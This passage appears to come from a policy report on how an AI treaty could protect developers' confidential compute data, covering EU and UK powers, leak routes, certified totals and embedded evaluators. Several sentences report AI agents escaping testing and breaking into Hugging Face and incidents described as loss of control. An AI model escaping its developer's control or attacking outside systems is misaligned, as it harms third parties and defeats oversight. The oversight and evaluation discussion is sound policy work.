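Chinese companies received requests too, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission's powers cover developers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, so its "own" developers include OpenAI, Google and any Chinese firm that offers a model in Europe. If the EU joined an AI agreement, it might hold figures that could confirm or contradict an American or Chinese declaration, though it might not be able to use them.

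All the companies answered the August requests, but on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there had been and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* also quotes her as saying that officials sometimes learned of incidents from the press. Even a company that is legally required to answer can't provide information it never recorded.

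It is also unclear when the Act begins to cover a model. Virkkunen says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply them during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this interpretation will cause legal disputes. A treaty that relied on the official's interpretation would leave out models that a developer trains and keeps to itself, which the Chinese rules also leave out.

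The figures may also be inexact, because Commission guidelines accept estimates of training compute within 30% of the true amount. A developer could use 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and honestly report 9.1 × 10^25, just under the treaty's threshold. The Commission also has to take most figures on trust. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute. The Commission has at least begun to build its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

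### Market data in a security treaty

The Commission collects all this to regulate a market. It would probably need new legislation to collect data for an arms control treaty, or to pass on what it already has.

Article 91 requires the Commission to state the purpose of each request, and the information must be necessary for assessing compliance with the Act or for the work of its scientific panel. A request made only to fill in a treaty declaration would fail that test. It is less clear whether the Commission could use information it already holds in such a declaration. The confidentiality rules (*Article 78 Confidentiality*, a copy of the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) protect trade secrets and source code, and require officials to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

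The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks. It held that national officials could not use companies' answers to the European Commission as evidence in a different kind of case, but could treat the information as a reason to open their own investigation. By analogy, a European delegate who had read a developer's file might know which question to raise in the compliance commission but be unable to show anyone the file. The courts might not apply this reasoning to the AI Act.

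Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The CAC might formally qualify because it is a regulator, but a delegation from China's foreign ministry or army would not. Before sharing the figures with the CAC, the Commission would have to find that they would be adequately protected in Beijing, and a developer could challenge that finding in the EU's courts.

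National security complicates matters further, because it remains mainly the responsibility of the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the Act leaves those powers alone and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A chatbot sold to both shops and armies isn't exclusively military, so the Act still covers it. But Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. France might well refuse to let the EU declare a training run that the French armed forces had paid for.

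The EU has solved this kind of problem for uranium. Euratom, its nuclear inspectorate, collects companies' uranium accounts under European law and passes them to the IAEA under a 1970s agreement made for that purpose. An AI agreement could give the AI Office the same job, with a new EU law specifying which figures it may send and to whom.

### What Britain gets by asking

Britain has no general law on advanced AI models. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models with the developers' consent. Even so, in May 2026 AISI was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly, while the European Commission was still waiting for access.

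British officials obtained more from developers through trust and technical skill than the Commission had through the EU's unfinished powers. But a developer that gives AISI access for a safety test has not agreed to disclose how many chips it used. The developer could refuse, especially if AISI wanted to share the answer with China. A company could also sue for breach of confidence if officials passed on information against the terms on which they received it.

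Several British laws allow officials to demand information, though for other purposes. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers question companies about takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from the online services it supervises. Neither power is suited to requiring regular reports on training runs.

As in the United States, signing a treaty would not by itself bind British companies, so Parliament would have to pass an act. It did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, giving ministers the power to demand the information Britain must declare. A government with a majority could pass a similar act for AI fairly quickly. The larger difficulty is that Google DeepMind, the best-known developer in London, belongs to an American company. The act could oblige its British staff to answer questions,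 but some of the training records and most of the chips might be in the United States.

The table shows what each government could do with the law as it stood in early December 2026.

| Party | Power to demand data | Power to pass it abroad | Protection for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Very broad through the security agencies; routine filings cover public services and mostly concern content | Needs official approval, or a treaty that settles the matter; state secrets and export rules may block it | Officials must keep trade secrets, but a firm has little chance of resisting the state in court |
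| European Union | Strong for models on the EU market, including training compute; doubtful for models in testing | Only to regulators under a confidentiality agreement; a security treaty probably needs new legislation | Limits on purpose, a duty to delete data, and access to the EU's courts |
| United Kingdom | Mostly voluntary, through AISI | Depends on what the firm agreed to; a treaty duty needs an act of Parliament | The firm can refuse to take part, or sue for breach of confidence |
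| United States | Partial and untested under the DPA; model tests are voluntary | Doubtful without a new statute | Strong: court review, the Trade Secrets Act and possible compensation |

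## How could data given to a commission reach commercial rivals?

Most of these protections apply only after a leak, and they help only if the developer notices it. To compare the ways a leak could happen, suppose the US commissioner gives the commission a full account of the training run in the earlier example, which used 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An American or Chinese competitor would want that account.

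### How long a secret stays valuable

The damage depends partly on how quickly the information goes out of date. The periods in this table are rough estimates.

| Leaked fact | How long it helps a rival | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Size and dates of a run | Months, until the model is on sale | Change its launch plans |
| Utilisation | Perhaps a year or two, until the hardware changes | Little, but the rival still has to do the engineering |
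| Training method | Often years, unless someone publishes it | Invent a better one, or sue if it can prove theft |
| Model weights | Until much better models are easy to get | Almost nothing, because it can't recall the copies |

Stolen weights lose commercial value as newer models appear, but a criminal could still misuse them. A commission would rarely need to hold weights, so its most valuable documents would probably be those that describe training methods.

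### From a government to its own companies

The other government could tell its own developers what it has learnt. An official could do this without handing over a document, for example by advising a favoured company to improve its chip utilisation. Given the ties between the Chinese state and some developers, this is probably the most likely route for a valuable training method to reach a rival. A chip count is less likely to be passed on this way because it isn't worth risking a diplomatic dispute.

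China has a similar reason to worry. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts to copy their models, including the tactics used and the "actors involved". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reasonably treats this as ordinary cyber defence, but it also means American officials brief developers about their Chinese competitors. China would want a rule keeping treaty data out of those briefings.

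Kratsios was responding to a dispute about *distillation*, in which a developer sends another model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer doesn't need to see the other model's weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a single account might not have looked unusual.

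On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (those three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Just Security, which supports sanctions over distillation, had conceded in its article on the April measures that the public record didn't show how much any particular Chinese developer relied on it.

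China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use and said American companies extensively distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but repeated its willingness to hold talks on AI.

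The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* shows that the American agencies agree. The more specific accusation is that Chinese companies used false accounts and other indirect routes to get around the developers' terms of use. The ministry called the accusations baseless without discussing those accounts, and complained that American user agreements contained unfair geographical restrictions.

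None of this involved confidential government data. If the accusations are true, a rival can learn a great deal from a model that is on sale, and keeping chip counts secret would not prevent that. Even if a government knew about the copying, that would not prove that its officials pass secrets to companies. But the dispute does suggest that the commission should receive only the lines it needs from a model's working notes. An incident report might include the full notes, which developers often hide from customers, partly to make distillation harder.

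### People who change employers

Data could reach a rival through a delegation that includes engineers from competing companies. If someone from OpenAI helps to prepare an answer about Google's training run, she learns about the run lawfully and can't forget it afterwards. This is almost certain to happen if the delegation shares one set of papers, but officials can easily prevent it by showing each company's staff only their own employer's data.

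Officials who later join a developer are harder to guard against. Few people understand large training runs, and some of them move between companies and government. Paul Christiano, for example, had worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. For a year after officials leave government, federal ethics law bars those who worked on a treaty negotiation from using its confidential information to advise anyone about that negotiation. The law does not stop them from taking a job with a developer, and California, where several of the largest developers are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

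Over ten years, at least one commission official seems likely to take a job with a rival developer. The former official might remember a few figures, most of them already out of date. The developer that supplied the data would lose more if the official remembered that it had tried an unusual training method and that the method had worked.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how much one person with legitimate access can take. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that over about a year from May 2022, he moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer a few months after he began moving the files. In 2023 he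 founded his own company in China. One of its documents contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. While Ding was in China, an intern sometimes used Ding's badge at Google to make it seem that he was at work.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Ding had applied to a government-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the period covered by the charges.

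On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison, less one day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. (He also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts at $2,500 and Business Today (2026) at $25,000.)

Ding took the files from his employer's own systems, and a delegate to a commission should never have that kind of access. His case is more useful as a warning about how hard it is to prove a government's involvement. Prosecutors had the files, the cloud account and the company documents, but still could not tie the theft to a government to the criminal standard of proof. A developer that had only noticed a Chinese rival using its method would have far less evidence.

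### Break-ins

On 10 April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers arrived in the Netherlands. The next day they hired a car and began scouting the area around the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, while Dutch intelligence watched them. The OPCW was then working to identify the substance used in the March nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, which Britain blamed on Russia.

Four men took rooms at the Marriott next to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and parked with the boot of their car facing the building. The boot held equipment for intercepting the OPCW's Wi-Fi traffic and login codes, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, and the antenna was hidden under a coat. Dutch officers, with British help, stopped the operation on 13 April, and the Netherlands expelled the men. A news report archived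 by News Sniffer adds that the operation followed a failed attempt to break in with deceptive emails. The men also had train tickets to Basel and had searched online for a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that works on chemical weapons.

Russia denied wrongdoing. If the Dutch account is correct, a treaty member tried to hack the treaty's own inspectorate, and the precautions the OPCW asks of its staff could not have prevented that. The target was probably the Salisbury investigation, though, and nothing published suggests the men wanted companies' secrets. The OPCW also keeps its most sensitive files on a separate network, so the men might not have been able to reach them through the Wi-Fi.

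A US-China commission could operate without a permanent secretariat, as the nuclear commissions did. That would remove one target, but each government would still hold the other's declarations and its own companies' original reports. In the US, the Commerce Department would probably collect the developers' reports. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read the emails of the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, though China denied involvement. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the reports from the department even if no one at the commission made a mistake.

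A commission that holds data about the leading AI developers will almost certainly face attempts to break in. Their chance of success depends on how much data it stores and for how long. A break-in could be the most damaging kind of leak, because a thief can take every company's file at once. Delegates could reduce the loss by deleting detailed records after answering a question and keeping only the conclusion.

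### Courts and information requests

A rival could also use the law to get the data. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission was investigating St. Regis, a paper company, and demanded the company's copies of reports it had filed with the Census Bureau. The Bureau had promised to keep those reports confidential, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that the promise protected only the government's copies. Congress changed the law the next year to protect the copies companies keep.

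An AI statute would need the same protection, because competitors sue each other. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made years of emails from OpenAI's founders public. Judges often let only the other side's outside lawyers read trade secrets, which makes a direct leak less likely, but if a public filing reveals a secret by mistake, the disclosure can't be undone.

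Governments sometimes publish records themselves after an incident, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. Those records revealed more about the response than about OpenAI's technology. An ordinary information request for technical data would probably fail if the statute contained a proper exemption. The more realistic danger is that officials might release data after an embarrassing incident to show that they were not at fault.

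### When American rivals prepare together

Suppose six American developers meet to help the government prepare its declaration, and each describes the chips it will receive next year and the training runs it plans. If a developer learns that none of the others will have a larger model before the summer, it could safely delay its own or raise prices, even if nobody at the meeting suggested doing so.

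American antitrust law can treat such an exchange as illegal if it harms customers, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Companies have some freedom to lobby the government jointly, but that freedom would not clearly protect them if they shared business plans while doing so.

Developers are already cautious about sharing far less sensitive information. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were limiting what they told each other about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow exchanges of security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account. It recommends that the authorities confirm this formally, as they did for ordinary cyber threats in 2014, and that Congress add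 a legal safe harbour. Sharing future training plans would be harder to defend because they are closer to business strategy.

The Defense Production Act (DPA), under terms Congress set in 1991, provides a possible antitrust defence for companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement. According to the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the Act gives no other antitrust protection. A company must prove that it qualifies for the defence, and it loses the defence if its opponent shows that the company acted in order to break antitrust law. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably serve the agreement's purpose. An agreement can last five years before it needs renewal.

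In a June 2026 memo, Trump gave the defence secretary authority to use this part of the Act for munitions makers, after the war with Iran had raised concerns about missile stocks. A Pentagon official said he had been working since about September to set up an agreement with companies across the defence industry, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The memo started the legal process, but it is not evidence that the companies had begun to cooperate. The munitions makers also share a purpose that plainly concerns national defence. For AI, the president would have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. He could probably do so, since Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) notes that "national defence" also covers preparing for national emergencies.

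The defence has drawbacks for developers. The procedure creates transcripts and other records that could also be stolen, even though classified information and trade secrets are exempt from public access. The defence would not protect developers against the European Commission, which enforces its own competition law.

The oil industry is a closer precedent. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States and its allies agreed to share oil in an emergency, which required competing companies to exchange supply data. Congress gave the companies antitrust protection in a separate law in 1975. Under the U.S. Code section *International voluntary agreements*, the Energy Secretary writes the rules with the Attorney General's approval, after both consult the State Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A 1976 executive order dealt with classifying information from the programme's advisory bodies.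 Congress could write a similar law for an AI treaty.

But the allies wanted the oil companies to coordinate deliveries, while AI developers mostly need to report facts. Each developer could send its figures to the government separately, and officials could prepare the declaration. Developers would meet only to agree on matters such as how to count repeated calculations, which would pose much less antitrust risk.

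### Does any exchange with China cost more than it gains?

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market American think tank R Street Institute, supports talks but opposes any binding agreement. It argues that such an agreement constrains the side that obeys it and gives an advantage to the side that cheats or leaves. When Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, years of treaty limits had shaped the other powers' fleets. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge germ weapons programme. R Street thinks an AI agreement would be at least as risky, because nobody can tell permitted research programmes from forbidden ones, and there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" to count.

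R Street does not discuss company secrets, but the argument easily extends to them. The United States might give China accurate figures and receive false ones in return. The exposure would harm American companies without giving US officials any accurate information.

Inspectors would have something to count, because most proposals limit chips or training compute rather than parameters, and inspectors can at least partly check those against sales, buildings and electricity use. R Street is right that the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do. Compute is an imperfect measure too, since better methods let developers get more from the same chips.

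The biological treaty had no inspectors, so its failure is a better argument against unverified promises than against all promises. But stronger verification usually means showing the other side more company data. The naval example is weaker than it looks because Japan gave notice in December 1934 and remained bound by the treaty until the end of 1936, which gave the others two years to prepare.

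Which side gains more also depends on which facts they exchange. American developers and their investors announce many of their largest data centres, so China might learn little from a declaration of chips that it couldn't find out anyway. Washington could learn much more from a Chinese declaration, including how many restricted American chips had reached China. Exchanging training methods would probably leave the United States worse off, because leading Chinese developers already publish many of theirs. R Street's objection is therefore strong against exchanging methods but fairly weak against exchanging chip counts.

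The talks that R Street prefers would not entirely avoid this problem, because a useful warning about an AI incident would also contain facts from a developer's records.

### What might deter a leak

Delay is the easiest way to protect facts that soon lose their commercial value. If the commission received the exact size of a training run six months after it ended, a rival would gain little from learning it. A commission that wanted to prevent forbidden runs would need notice beforehand, but the developer could give a range then and the exact figure after the model's release. Delay would not protect a training method, which could still be valuable years later.

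Limiting the number of people who read a file helps protect any kind of secret. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten readers (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% with 100. The 1% is a guess, and people don't leak independently, but the comparison shows why a government should name the few officials who may read a company's figures and log every time they do.

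Marked copies could help identify a leaker. If a document's author writes ten sentences in two slightly different ways each, the combinations give 1,024 distinct versions, enough for every reader to get a different one. A copy that turns up at a rival company can then be traced to the reader who received it. But a reader can memorise the important number, or two readers can compare their copies and remove the differences. Ding's 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted Google's material into a notes application and turned the notes into PDFs, which would have removed any mark in the layout of the original files. The declared figures cannot vary between copies, because some of the declarations would then be false.

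Criminal penalties mainly deter a government's own staff. According to Reuters, economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison for each count and theft of trade secrets up to ten, though Ding received less than one year in total. A foreign delegate would normally have immunity from prosecution. The Netherlands expelled the four Russians, who were travelling on official passports, rather than prosecuting them. A government that had ordered its delegate to leak would be unlikely to punish him.

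Compensation helps the developer more than it deters the leaker. American taxpayers fund the US government's liability under the 1998 chemical weapons Act, which gives American officials a reason to be careful but costs China nothing. A treaty could instead make the state that received the data pay. The two sides would then need an arbitrator they both trusted, and the developer would need evidence of where the leak began.

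Suspending the exchange punishes the other government directly. It should work if

chance of detection × value of the lost exchange > gain from the leak

If a secret is worth $500 million to a Chinese developer and the United States has a 10% chance of tracing the leak, China would have to value the rest of the exchange at more than $5 billion for the risk of losing it to outweigh the gain from leaking. A government might well put that value on knowing about its rival's largest training runs, but would be less likely to if it could learn about them from satellites and news reports.

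Suspending data sharing also hurts the government that stops sharing. After Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023, the United States withheld its own in response. Russia did not resume, and both sides knew less about each other's nuclear forces until the treaty expired. After a leak of AI companies' data, the United States might do better to withhold only individual companies' figures and keep sending national totals. China would then have a reason to cooperate, both to regain the company figures and to keep receiving the totals.

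## Should states declare firm-level data or certified totals?

Cutting off company figures after a leak while still sending national totals makes sense only if the totals are useful on their own. The other side can learn nearly everything it needs from a total for some rules, but for others an accurate total could still hide a violation.

### From a company's records to one number

*Firm-level data* links a declared fact to a particular company, site, model or training run. A *state-certified aggregate* is a national total that a government compiles from its companies' data and vouches for, without revealing any company's figure. The chemical weapons treaty uses both, and an AI agreement could also use something in between. The table shows what the US commissioner might hand over for a three-month period in which American developers used 10^27 FLOP for training.

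| Form | What the other delegation would read |
|---|---|
| Firm-level data | A named company trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP at its Texas site between July and September |
| Coded company names | Developer C trained one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Size bands | Nine runs below 10^26 FLOP, two between 10^26 and 10^27, none above |
| Totals by region | West 6 × 10^26 FLOP, South 3 × 10^26, rest of the country 10^26 |
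| National total | 10^27 FLOP |
| National total, with full records held at home | 10^27 FLOP, and a right to see some of the records after a challenge |

A code protects a company only while readers can't guess which company it stands for. They might identify Developer C because few companies own a 100-megawatt cluster, or because its run ended just before a well-known model went on sale. If C keeps the same code from one quarter to the next, a single correct guess links it to every declaration made under that code. New codes every quarter would prevent that, but then the other side couldn't tell whether a run that stopped in September had resumed in October.

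Keeping the full records at home requires more procedures. Each developer files a complete account with its national authority, which sends only the total abroad. If the other party doubts the total, it names a quarter or a site, and the authority has to open the matching records to a few agreed officials. The developer has to seal its records beforehand so that it can't rewrite them once a challenge arrives.

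The parties would also have to ration challenges. Commerce expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. With four challenges a year, China could examine all 15 in less than four years without a serious suspicion about any of them. Rationing would not stop a government from refusing a challenge, but Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in itself.

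### Which rules a total can test

If the agreement capped each country's training compute at 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP a quarter, China could judge American compliance from the national total of 10^27 FLOP, without knowing how much each company used. It could also compare that total with its own estimate of the chips in the United States, since both figures cover the whole country.

A certified total may not show whether developers have kept to a limit on single training runs. If a country declares a total of 3 × 10^26 FLOP under a treaty that allows no run above 10^26, its developers may have carried out one run of 3 × 10^26, three times the limit, or six runs of 5 × 10^25, each half the limit.

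Knowing the number of runs helps a little. If the country declared only two, at least one must have used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP or more, so that run broke the limit. If it declared six, the commission could not tell whether any run broke the limit, because one could have used nearly all the compute and the other five almost none. A total can clear a country only when it is below the limit for one run.

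A state can declare compliance without naming any developer if it reports runs by size band, for example "six runs below 10^26, none above." But the other side still cannot check the declaration, because that requires someone to know which chips a particular run used and when.

Data about buildings would not be enough either. Scher and Thiergart warn that many small clusters, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, could train a large model together. Twenty of them would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. They would probably work less well than that single cluster, because the connections between sites are slower. But if they worked equally well, each site would contribute about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to a run of 3 × 10^26. Every site would look harmless by itself, so the records have to cover the whole run across all sites.

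Totals are even less useful for safety tests and incidents. If a state declares that nine out of ten models passed their tests, other states can't tell which one failed or whether it went on sale. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a loss of control. A count like that might show that a problem was growing, but a government whose health portal has just been breached wants the log of that breach.

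### How a total can expose a company

Even when a total is enough to answer the question, it may reveal a company's confidential figure. Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they publish figures for an industry with few firms. Their simplest safeguard is to require a minimum number of contributors, normally three, because if there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

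AI may fail even that test. The blogger Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Even with Google included, a declaration that covered only the very largest training runs might well combine data from just two or three companies. A count of all advanced chips would include many more, since cloud providers and other businesses own them too.

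Having three or more contributors isn't always enough. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical agencies, recommends the *p-percent rule*. Add up all the companies' figures, then remove the two largest. If what remains is less than p percent of the largest company's figure, the total is unsafe to publish. In symbols, with X for the total and x₁ and x₂ for the two largest figures, a total is unsafe when

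X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Suppose four American developers used 60, 32, 5 and 3 units of compute, where one unit is 10^25 FLOP, and officials chose p = 15. Subtracting the two largest figures from the total of 100 leaves 8. That is less than 15% of the largest figure, which is 9, so the total is unsafe.

The rule is built around the second-largest company because it can make the best guess. It subtracts its own 32 from 100 and learns that the largest company used no more than 68. The true figure is 60, so the estimate is only about 13% too high. The third company can get no lower than 95, and an outsider who knows nothing but the total can get no lower than 100. (The cut-off is a convention. If the smallest company had used 4 units instead of 3, the remainder would have been 9 and the new total, 101, would have passed.)

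A national total protects companies better in a commission that meets in private than in a published table, as long as it doesn't leak and neither government publishes it. The second-largest American developer could subtract its own figure from a published American total to estimate the largest developer's, but it would not normally see a total declared in private. The Chinese officials who would see it have no figure of their own in the total to subtract.

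Chinese officials could still subtract whatever they already knew. If they had worked out the figures 32 and 5 from satellite pictures and company announcements, they could put the largest developer at no more than 63. The handbook has a stricter version of the rule for readers who know several companies' figures, but it says an agency usually can't tell how much its readers know.

Breaking the total down by region makes it easier to work out a single firm's figure. If the United States declared 100 for the country, 63 for the West and 32 for the South, and left out the Northeast because only one developer worked there, anybody could work out that the missing figure was 5. Statisticians prevent this by withholding a second region, which leaves the commission with less to check. Changes in the total over time can also reveal a firm's data. If the total rose from 100 to 140 in the quarter when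 one company opened a much-advertised data centre, most of the extra 40 would probably belong to that company.

The handbook also says that an agency must keep its value of p secret. If the second company knew that officials released only totals safe at p = 5, it could divide 68 by 1.05 and lower its ceiling for the largest company to about 65. A treaty that spelt out its statistical rules would reveal p, so each government should probably set p domestically and not discuss it.

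Vaguer totals protect the companies' data better. Under a cap of 110 units, the United States could declare only that it had used less than 110. The second company's best guess for the largest company's use would then be 78, which is 30% too high, and China would still learn that the total was under the cap. Ranges are much less useful when the cap falls inside one. A declaration of "75 to 125" would protect the companies a little better, but China couldn't tell from it whether the United States had stayed under 110.

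### What certification is worth

A foreign delegation has little reason to trust an American company's report. Certification makes the American government answerable for the report. The government can prosecute a company that lies to it and can compare the report with chip sales and electricity bills that Chinese officials can't get. But the government is also one of the parties the commission is supposed to check.

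A government under a national cap gains by underreporting, because its developers can use whatever compute it hides. It may also want to hide work for its own armed forces. Sometimes it gains by overreporting. If the parties agreed to freeze compute at 2027 levels, each would have a reason to exaggerate its 2027 figure.

A certified total is easy to falsify because one official can change the number, while false run records have to fit the chips, dates and power supply of every site they mention. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and staff interviews among the checks that governments could set up quickly, but note that the value of these checks depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. Falsifying a total may require very few accomplices, which would make these checks less useful.

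Inspectors also can't do much with a total. Suppose a country has ten sites and lies about one. If it declares each site separately and inspectors visit two at random every quarter, they have a 20% chance of visiting the misreported site each quarter, and about a two-thirds chance of visiting it at least once over five quarters (1 − 0.8^5). If the country declares only a total, inspectors can visit the same site, measure its output exactly and still have no declared figure to compare it with.

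An honest government can also certify a false total if one of its developers deceives it. If the largest of the four companies reported 42 units instead of 60, the total would be 82 instead of 100, and the country would appear to comply with a cap of 90. The United States has no office with a legal duty to audit figures like these.

Poor protection makes this kind of deception more likely. sdcTools points out that if a company sees that rivals can work out its figure, it may refuse to answer the next survey, or give false data if the survey is compulsory. Either response could make the government's later totals less accurate.

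The largest developer might discover in November that its summer report accidentally left out repeated calculations and should have listed 90 units instead of 60. The national total would rise from 100 to 130, above the cap of 110 that the country had declared it was meeting. The United States would be responsible to China for the breach, whoever made the mistake, and the company would be responsible to the United States. Officials would therefore have a strong reason to hide the error. A treaty could reduce that incentive by letting a party correct its figures within, say, a year without penalty for the false declaration, provided that it does so before anyone challenges them. The party would still have to remedy the excess itself.

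Congress could require AI developers' chief executives to certify their companies' compute figures, just as the law already makes chief executives certify financial reports. An executive who had to sign the figure personally would at least ask how the engineers had calculated it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone still has to check the engineers' work, and one option is to use *embedded evaluators*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving these outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

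Amodei wanted the evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Checking a training log would fit that description well.

In October, Anthropic became the first developer to give outside model evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six evaluators, who work for the nonprofit METR, also received company computers and office space. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Compute is not among these exclusions, and a person can add up chip-hours without knowing a model's design. METR could therefore probably check the size of a training run at Anthropic if both agreed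 that this was part of METR's job.

Passing the figure on to a government would be harder. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may publicly question those redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. It would therefore very likely want a figure like this redacted. An evaluator supporting a government's certificate would need an explicit right to report the figure to that government.

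OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model and records of the model's actions. Those records suit that purpose but would not show how many chips the run used.

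In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. None checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property and can choose which employees Apollo talks to. A company with those rights could keep an evaluator away from the only engineer who knew about an undeclared run.

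One of Apollo's terms would be worth copying in a certification system. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The same rule would put the company on record for every figure, and if it refused to attest to one, the government would know to investigate it.

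Evaluators also have to be independent of the companies they check. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which no uniform rules protect the evaluator.

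METR has shown some independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on how far AI was speeding up research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey sample was too small. A government would want this kind of judgment before it signed a certificate. But METR was reviewing a document that Anthropic had chosen to show it, which is easier than finding a training run that a company has left out.

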